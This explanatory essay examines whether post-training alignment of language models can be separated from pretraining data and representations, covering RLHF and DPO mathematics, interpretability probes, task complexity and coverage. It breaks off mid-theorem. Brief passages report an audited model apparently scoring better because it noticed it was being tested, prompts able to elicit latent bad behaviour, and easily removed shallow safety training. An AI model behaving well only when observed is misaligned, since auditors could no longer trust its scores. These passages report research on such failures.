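# Whether post-training alignment can be separated from a language model's pretraining data and representations

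## What are pretraining and post-training, and what would it mean to separate them?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers its output depends on. Developers do this in two broad steps. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training covers all the training that follows, and turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain manner. Most alignment work, the effort to make a model behave as people intend, happens during post-training.

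Researchers disagree about whether post-training alignment can succeed independently of pretraining. Some think post-training mainly changes how a model uses what it has already learned, so biases from the pretraining text remain. Others think post-training can overwrite those biases and that it also introduces new ones.

### From raw text to a base model

Pretraining starts with text, mostly from the web. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* puts the usual amount at 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens, and adds that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times more than they use. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An optimiser then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Written out, training minimises

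$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. The formula has no term for truth or fairness. Once a stereotype in a forum post has passed the filters, the model learns to predict it in the same way as a date in an encyclopedia.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a late part of base-model training on a smaller, higher-quality data mix, used another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, prepared the models for long documents. The result is a base model, which is the model before any post-training.

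A base model continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a reference page might. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, treats the fragment as a question and answers it in a full sentence about Bush. Both models encode the fact, but post-training has changed how the model responds to the opening.

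### What post-training changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. It uses the same formula as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of prompts with good answers. This teaches the model the format of a conversation and the habits shown in the examples. Lambert points out that SFT still trains the model token by token, whereas later methods train it using judgments of whole responses.

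Preference optimisation trains a model on judgements of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the assistant to give responses that score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Both methods penalise the assistant for departing from a reference model, a frozen copy usually taken at the end of SFT. They shift probability among responses the model could already give, towards those the judges preferred.

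Developers also use reinforcement learning when a program can check the answer, for example in mathematics or code. The model attempts a problem, the checker returns a reward, and training makes successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a common method of this kind, scores a group of the model's own answers against one another. Because no one has to write the ideal answer in advance, the model can learn methods that no example demonstrated. The Olmo team ran SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order for its main assistants, but also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model to study how the earlier data affect the outcome.

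The boundary between pretraining and post-training is blurred. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining, so their base model has seen assistant-like text before post-training begins. Assistants also shape the text that later base models learn from. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that post-trained models filtered and generated some of the pretraining data for Alibaba's Qwen models, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) observes that people now write online about their conversations with chatbots, which adds descriptions of assistants to later training data. A released "base" checkpoint is therefore an imperfect stand-in for a model that has seen only raw human writing. Training after pretraining can also use similar text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and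 colleagues, 2026) describes training a finished base model on synthetic documents that resemble pretraining text.

### Representations and how researchers read them

A model processes words as lists of numbers, called vectors. Older systems gave each word one fixed vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it in text. The distances between these vectors can reflect stereotypes. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) gives the example that the vector for "she" might lie closer to the vector for "cooking" than the vector for "he" does. Current models compute new vectors, called activations, for every token at every layer, so a word's vectors depend on its context. A representation is a pattern in these activations that carries information about something, such as the language of a text or the gender of a person in it.

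A researcher can look for a representation by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. A typical probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is an activation vector, $w$ and $b$ are learned during training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple rule can extract, though the model may not use it.

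A probe finds only properties that somebody thought to look for. It also has to cope with superposition, the overlap of several features in the same units, which *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) describes as a central difficulty in reading individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder addresses both problems by splitting activations into many features, few of them active at once. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), an encoder turns the activation vector $h$, which has $D$ numbers, into a much longer code $z$ of $K$ numbers, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from it:

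$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = g(W_d z + b_d), \qquad K \gg D.$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes with many active entries, while the language model stays fixed. Researchers then interpret a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly.

Probes and sparse autoencoders do not show on their own that a feature causes behaviour. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) states that the evidence it gets from them is diagnostic. To show causation, a researcher has to add or delete the feature and check whether the output changes.

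These tools let researchers distinguish two kinds of bias. Expressed bias is a systematic slant in a model's outputs. Encoded bias is a social or political association that a researcher can read from the model's activations, whether or not it shows in the outputs. A base model could contain a direction that corresponds to a bias without ever showing that bias in its outputs. Similarly, an assistant could pass every test of its answers and still encode the association that the tests were meant to detect. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between behavioural and representational alignment.

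### Four questions inside one word

"Separate" can refer to where a trait comes from, how long it lasts, how deep a correction goes, or who does the correcting. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

The natural way to test whether a trait comes from pretraining or post-training is to compare a base model with the assistant made from it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, do this for pairs of models from seven laboratories. They describe a dispute between two countries, then ask which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. They also swap the order of the countries to cancel out any tendency to choose the first name. This comparison shows where the bias in a model's answers originates. As they concede, it is weaker evidence about bias that a model encodes but may not express, because a base model may answer neutrally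 either because it has no preference or because a multiple-choice question fails to reveal one.

To test whether differences in pretraining survive post-training, researchers need base models that differ only in their pretraining data and then go through identical post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built such models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, in *Alignment Pretraining*. They varied how much text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI each model was trained on. They hoped to change the alignment prior, which is the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a given character.

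Post-training might remove a trait or only stop the model from expressing it, and the model could score better on a standard bias test in either case. Researchers can try to distinguish the two by changing the form of the question. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), for example, compares tasks that openly resemble a bias test with tasks that involve the same stereotypes less obviously. Researchers can also compare the model's activations before and after post-training, then intervene on whatever remains of the trait.

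The training signal used in post-training can itself be shaped by pretraining. Lambert notes that developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a model that has already gone through instruction training. The reward model has therefore been pretrained too, and any bias it acquired then could affect every score it gives. For this reason, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that focusing on the penalty for moving away from the reference model addresses only half of the problem. A program that checks arithmetic would not inherit such a bias, but nobody has a comparable program for checking fairness.

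The answers can combine in any way. Suppose a base model associates nursing with women. Post-training might erase the association completely, and then its origin in pretraining would not limit alignment. A preference for the developer's home country might instead begin in post-training and later be very hard to remove.

### The argument that pretraining sets a limit

The case against separability has three premises and a conclusion:

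1. A model that learns to predict text learns the associations in that text, including biased ones.
2. Post-training grades outputs. It does not grade the internal associations behind them.
3. What is not graded need not change.
4. Optimising outputs may therefore leave the source of a bias intact.

The first premise has the longest history. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) showed that a purely statistical model trained on ordinary web text reproduces biases that psychologists had measured in people. In 2021 Bender and colleagues extended the concern to large language models, which they expected to absorb the demographic and ideological slants of their training data. In 2023 Feng and colleagues traced political bias to the political content of pretraining corpora. Bladon and Bent observe that this work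 treats bias as inherited from the data, so a remedy has to change the data.

The second and third premises rest on the fact that two settings of the weights receive the same score if they give the same responses to every graded prompt, however differently they produce them. Training therefore does not directly favour the setting without the biased association, yet the two can respond differently to prompts that nobody graded. Kutasov and colleagues suggest something similar about conduct. They hypothesise that where safety training has gaps, a model tends to revert to expectations from pretraining about how an AI would behave.

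*You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), describes a broader chain in which patterns in the data shape a model's internal structure, and that structure determines how the model generalises to new situations. SFT, RLHF and DPO change the training data or feedback, so they affect the internal structure only indirectly. Two models can perform equally well in training but compute their answers in different ways, and then behave differently after release.

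The paper also gives a mathematical reason why training might settle on the wrong structure. It compares a simple solution that is slightly inaccurate and misaligned with a complex solution that is accurate and aligned. The tool is singular learning theory, which studies learners, neural networks among them, in which many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. For a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples, the log-odds in favour of the simple solution are approximately

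$$c \log n - a\,n$$

where $a$ is the extra error per example of the simple solution and $c$ is the extra complexity of the aligned one. The simple solution stays more probable as long as $n/\log n$ is smaller than $c/a$. With invented values of $c = 50$ and $a = 0.01$, it keeps its lead until about 54,500 examples. Training data can therefore specify aligned behaviour perfectly and still, in a limited quantity, produce a cruder substitute.

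The derivation is a proof of concept, as its authors acknowledge. Developers train models by gradient descent, which only partly resembles Bayesian learning. The derivation also begins from a generic starting point, so it does not calculate what happens to an association that pretraining has already built. The paper's claim covers post-training as well, since post-training data also shape structure. The authors accept that SFT and RLHF are surprisingly effective at turning text predictors into assistants, but they worry that the resulting structures may be shallow and may fail when circumstances change. They also consider the objection that trial and error has worked well so far. They reply that engineers built the steam engine by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics once they pushed it to dangerous pressures.

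### The case for post-training

The weak point of the limiting argument is its step from "need not change" to "does not change". Developers grade outputs, but the optimiser can use those grades to adjust weights at every layer of the network. If a biased association contributes to a penalised answer, training can lower the penalty by weakening the association or by keeping it from affecting answers in the situations that developers test. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and the result may depend on the training method and the breadth of the prompts.

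The scale of post-training has also changed. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, base-model training took about 47 days and post-training about 9, but the proportions are now very different at the largest companies. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. An argument that treats post-training as a minor adjustment to a pretrained model fits the older proportions better. However, computing time is a rough measure of influence. Much of the computing in post-training goes into generating and grading long attempts at difficult tasks, and a model can improve greatly at software engineering without any change in its social associations.

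Some biases may also begin in post-training. People choose the example responses, write the rules for raters and decide which topics call for caution, and any of these choices can introduce a slant that the base model did not express. Bladon and Bent argue this about geopolitical bias. If they are right, cleaning the pretraining corpus would not remove such a bias, and auditors would need to examine the developer's post-training decisions. Lambert likewise rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that post-training mostly teaches a style of answering.

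Anthropic's *The persona selection model* falls between these two views. It proposes that a base model learns to simulate many human-like characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, without fundamentally changing its nature. Pretraining would then have a lasting effect, but post-training would still have considerable influence over which character the model plays. Anthropic is less sure that this description is complete or will continue to hold, because longer and more intensive post-training could produce systems that depend less on the characters learned from text.

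## How much of an aligned model's behaviour is already in the base model?

The best-known claim that post-training adds little is the superficial alignment hypothesis. *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed that a model acquires what it knows and can do "almost entirely" in pretraining, and that alignment then shows it which of the many formats it has learned to use in a conversation with a person. On this view, a base model can already continue a text as a forum thread, a news report or a helpful reply, and alignment teaches it to pick the helpful reply. As evidence, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples and obtained an assistant that followed instructions well.

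### Early support and early criticism

Other researchers soon argued for the hypothesis on different grounds. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sorts the arguments into three views. The data view is based on the number of training examples, as in Zhou and colleagues' work. The parametric view is based on the number of parameters that training has to change. For example, LoRA, a 2022 method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, which amount to less than 1% of the model's parameters. The inference-control view is that sometimes no weights have to change. In 2024, Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt that makes a base model follow instructions.

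This evidence shows how much a small intervention can do, but it is now of historical interest because the leading companies' post-training is no longer small.

Critics read the hypothesis as predicting that if a base model already has a capability, a few examples should be enough to bring it to its best performance. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) found that on many tasks performance keeps improving with much more fine-tuning or post-training, and concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute the dispute to the fact that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so one side could cite how quickly a model becomes good at a task and the other how long it takes to reach its best performance.

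### Measuring a task by its shortest program

Their remedy comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a function $S$ that scores each answer. For school mathematics, $S$ gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. A program's score is its average over inputs drawn from $p$. The complexity of the task at performance level $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$:

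$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems unaided would be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and calculate. The conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it may also use a model's weights $\theta$. The difference between the two is the information that the model holds about the task:

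$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

The hypothesis is then that many tasks that are complex without a pretrained model need only a short program once one is available. The definition includes the performance level because reaching 90% accuracy may take far less information than reaching 99%. It does not specify how short the program must be, or how high the score, for adaptation to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose these thresholds, so they plot score against program length.

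No algorithm can compute these shortest lengths in general, but a researcher can find an upper bound by writing a program and measuring its score and length. This works for the conditional complexity, but nobody knows how to write a reasonably short program that solves such tasks without a model. The difference $I(T_\delta; \theta)$ therefore remains unmeasured, and the experiments cannot show what percentage of an assistant's ability was already in the base model.

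To measure length in practice, the team counted the bits in a Python script and in any data or added weights that the script loads. The pretrained weights and standard software libraries cost nothing. They then built programs in three ways, one for each of the earlier views:

- A data program stores some training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and answers the test questions.
- A parametric program stores the weights of a finished LoRA adapter and attaches it to the model.
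- An inference-control program stores a prompt with a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and leaves the weights unchanged.

The team compressed the stored text with the language model itself. A token to which the model gives probability $q$ takes about $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Pretraining can therefore shorten a program both by reducing the number of examples the model needs and by reducing the space each example takes.

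The count includes only the size of the finished program, not the training used to find it. Even a short program can take a lot of training to find. For example, an adapter may have learned from all 395,000 problems in the mathematics training set, but only the adapter's size counts towards the total.

### Kilobytes, megabytes and gigabytes

The experiments used three open models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 in its 7-billion and 32-billion versions. Most experiments used the last checkpoint from the first training stage, before the midtraining that introduces instruction data into Olmo 3. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; translation from English to French; and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

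The three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems on their own. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. In translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

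On these figures, both sides of the earlier dispute could be right. The first few hundred bytes brought most of the improvement, but the last six percentage points took a program about 275 times as long, and a near-perfect score may require far more information still.

The team also compared checkpoints from different points in training. The best mathematics score they could reach with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. But a pretrained model could need a long program to reach its best score: about 0.6 megabytes for Olmo 3 in mathematics, about 3 megabytes for the same model on IFEval, and 6.2 gigabytes for SmolLM3 in mathematics. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) improved scores little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes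 it easy to reach. They note that both models' post-training data included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the fall in program length.

SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each occupy $4.8 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or six gigabytes. Its mathematics score levelled off at almost exactly that program length. A program that long can carry a complete new set of weights, so its score is weak evidence of what the original weights contained. The team's programs took the pretrained SmolLM3 to 58.4%, but this is not a firm ceiling. A program that stored the weights of the post-trained version would match that version's 82.8% at about the same length. The hypothesis that an ability is "accessible" from the base model is therefore trivially true of anything post-training produces, unless someone first sets a limit on program length.

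Two older results look different on this scale. Liu and colleagues (2024) compressed the whole change made by fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter, with little loss of performance. For SmolLM3, that would be 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the mathematics dataset. Chen and colleagues (2025) trained only a model's output layer, found that this was not enough for reasoning tasks, and inferred that learning to reason is more than superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that output-layer training produces programs that are neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to count only knowledge that a linear layer can extract.

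### From tasks to values

Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they "adapt" models to tasks, and avoid the word "align" to prevent confusion with AI safety research. The distinction matters here because they measured how well models do arithmetic, translate and follow checkable instructions, which doesn't test honesty or fairness.

A researcher could apply the same definition to a value. The inputs might be pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, with a score of 1 whenever the model rates both equally. But because the score is an average over the inputs, a program that discriminates in one case out of a thousand would still score 99.9%, and a situation missing from the input distribution would not count at all. Like any test of answers, the score also cannot show whether a bias was removed or only suppressed.

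A short program can still cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose a base model can imitate a million different characters equally well. Selecting one of them takes $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 20 bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary text, but the selection could decide whether the model comforts a distressed user or mocks them. If Anthropic's persona selection model is roughly right, much of alignment is a selection of this kind. A short program may also change most of the weights, since fine-tuning on a handful of examples can adjust all of them.

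About 20 bits would also select a cruel character. Task complexity measures how easily someone can obtain a behaviour from a model, whatever the model tends to do by default. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using it to assess dangerous capabilities, because if a model holds little information about an unsafe task, releasing its weights does not make that task easier. Critics of shallow safety training, which affects little more than the opening of a reply, have argued that aligned behaviour that is easy to install may also be easy to remove.

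Post-training also adds more than it needs to. A short program might be enough to make a base model polite and fair, but the developer's real examples and ratings contain much more than that, and some of the surplus may be a slant that nobody intended. Low task complexity therefore doesn't prove that an assistant's values came from pretraining.

For the same reason, these results do not support the view that pretraining limits alignment. They show that post-training can elicit many behaviours from a capable base model, and these may well include good behaviour. A limit would have to come from something else, such as poor coverage, where the base model gives the desired responses almost no probability.

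### Equal pretraining, unequal capability

Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic have since challenged the hypothesis as a claim about capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining minimises this loss, which is averaged per token, and a lower value means the model predicts unseen text better. Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) similarly describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and post-training as giving the model access to it.

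Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives the figures that support his argument. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

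| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only comparisons within a company make sense. The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. By comparison, the score on the public index of the research group Epoch AI rose by less than 3 points in the 14 months from the first GPT-4 to GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but no upper limit.

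The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which may miss differences in what the models know about other subjects. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) adds that OpenAI admits the set is small, and that a change of tokenizer may distort comparisons between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. o1 and o3 also write out long reasoning before they answer, so some of their advantage comes from this extra computation.

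Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that models learn their capabilities "almost entirely" during pretraining. A defender of the claim could reply that reinforcement learning only made hidden abilities easier to reach. Testing that would require the base model behind o3, whose weights OpenAI has not released, and a search for the shortest program that brings it to o3's score.

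The balance between pretraining and post-training also changes over time. In thezvi's reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, and pretraining has since begun to improve again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Capability scores have not accelerated as much, according to 机器之心, so a given drop in loss does not produce a fixed gain in capability.

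Kaplan offers evidence about alignment itself from four Claude models that were post-trained as a group. Anthropic then scored them for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better. The scores fell as the base models grew stronger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan's explanation is that stronger base models generalise better from alignment training, whereas intensive reinforcement learning can amplify any flaw in its rewards. He calls the evidence preliminary. There are only four models, and Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have improved its score. If the pattern holds, a base model affects alignment partly through how well it learns from post-training, as well as through any values it already has.

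## What does preference optimisation keep from the base model, mathematically?

If training reaches the optimum of its objective, we can calculate exactly how much of a reference model's behaviour survives preference optimisation. The result gives some support to the argument that pretraining limits alignment, but it also shows that a clear training signal can easily outweigh a biased starting point.

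### The best solution

Researchers call the model in training a policy and write it as $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the aim of RLHF as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

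Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, $r(x,y)$ is the score from the reward model, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

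For each prompt, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of a response is therefore proportional to its old probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward.

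*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and substituting for $r$ turns the objective for one prompt into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

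Physicists have long known this expression as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. Some papers use the inverse convention for $\beta$. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the exponent is $\beta \cdot r$ and the penalty has weight $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty.

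DPO targets the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fit the policy to the raters' comparisons. They assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability.

### Two base models and one reward

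Comparing two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt removes $Z(x)$, because it is the same for both. What remains is

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

The left side is the log-odds of $a$ against $b$ after training. It equals the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. Training two reference models with the same reward and the same $\beta$ adds the same amount to each model's log-odds, so the gap between them does not change.

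Suppose a question has two possible answers, one biased and one fair, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Model A initially gives the biased answer 80% of the time, and model B 50% of the time. The table shows the optimum for several reward differences in favour of the fair answer, and how often raters would choose that answer under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Reward difference | Raters choosing the fair answer | Model A, biased answers | Model B, biased answers |
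|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.139 | 53.5% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.018% | 0.005% |

A reward difference of 0.139 divides the odds of the biased answer by four, since $0.139/0.1 = 1.39$ and $e^{1.39}$ is about 4. This takes model A from 4:1 odds to even odds, and model B from even odds to 1:4. A's odds are four times B's in every row, though by the last row hardly any user would notice the difference. To reach the same rate of biased answers as B, A always needs an extra reward difference of 0.139, which is $\beta$ times the original gap in log-odds.

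The reference model's probabilities therefore matter most where raters are nearly indifferent. When two answers earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Suppose raters score short stories for style alone, and the reference model makes the nurse a woman nine times as often as a man. If the two versions of a story score equally, the optimum keeps the nine-to-one ratio. The limiting argument assumed only that what developers do not grade need not change, whereas the formula shows that the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers do not change at the optimum.

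*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested these relations in small simulations. When rewards were equal, training never favoured the initially less likely answer. In another simulation, the less likely of two good answers had a reward of 1.0 and the more likely one had 0.75. The formula predicts that the preference switches to the less likely answer when $\beta$ falls below about 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

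They also point out that the penalty is often weak in practice. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely answers about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. With settings like these, the optimum keeps hardly any of the reference model's preference wherever the reward consistently favours one side.

A developer can also choose a reward that cancels the inherited preference. GX-Chen and colleagues do this by adjusting the reward of every answer above a quality threshold. They choose one good answer $z$ as an anchor and give every other good answer $y$ the reward

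$$r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

An answer with low probability under the reference model receives a bonus that exactly offsets this disadvantage, so all good answers become equally probable at the optimum. In experiments on language models and on models that generate molecules, this improved both quality and diversity. The gap between A and B thus arises from giving both models the same reward. Removing it requires a different reward for each model, and someone has to identify which answers should count as equally good.

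The exact result requires the rewards to be the same. They may differ if each developer builds a reward model from its own base model and the reward model carries over that base model's values. A bias usually shows up in many differently worded responses, such as all those that recommend the male applicant. The gap between two such groups of responses stays exactly constant if all the responses within a group earn the same reward. Otherwise, the outcome also depends on which wordings each reference model favours.

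No finite reward reduces a probability to exactly zero. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) considers a model whose output distribution is a mixture that includes a badly behaved component with non-zero weight. The paper proves that if this component is sufficiently distinguishable from the rest, some prompt can bring out the bad behaviour, however small the weight is.

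### Answers the model almost never gives

According to the formula, training can make even a very unlikely answer common. If the reference model gives a fair answer with probability one in a million, its log-odds are about $-13.8$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ a reward advantage of 1.38 over every alternative would raise its probability to about 50%. But most reinforcement learning on language models is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses it has generated itself, so it can't be rewarded for an answer it never generates.

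The chance that an answer with probability $p$ appears at least once in $n$ independent samples is $1 - (1-p)^n$. This reaches one half when $n$ is about $\ln 2 / p$, or about 693,000 samples when $p$ is one in a million. A training run that sampled 16 responses to the same prompt on each of 100 visits would produce 1,600 samples, with roughly a 0.16% chance that the answer appears at least once.

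The calculation applies to a kind of answer, not to an exact wording. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small even when every token has a nonzero probability. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, yet models routinely produce such responses. Alignment therefore depends on the total probability of all acceptable answers. That total can also rise during training if the model is rewarded for similar answers, so 693,000 is an estimate for a model that does not change in the meantime.

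An answer this rare is a case of poor coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define coverage for a model $\hat\pi$ and a target distribution $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr\big[\,N \cdot \hat\pi(y \mid x) \le \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a randomly drawn prompt and $y$ is a response drawn from the target. In words, it is the share of the target's responses that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the target does. Despite the name, a lower value means better coverage. For Best-of-N, a method that draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for success.

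Their main theorem concerns how pretraining produces coverage. Let $n$ be the number of training examples and let $\hat\pi$ be the model that fits them best. Let $M(\alpha)$ be the number of models needed to approximate every model that training could choose, to within $\alpha$ in log-probability. If one of the available models matches the data distribution exactly, then for $N \ge 8$ and with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

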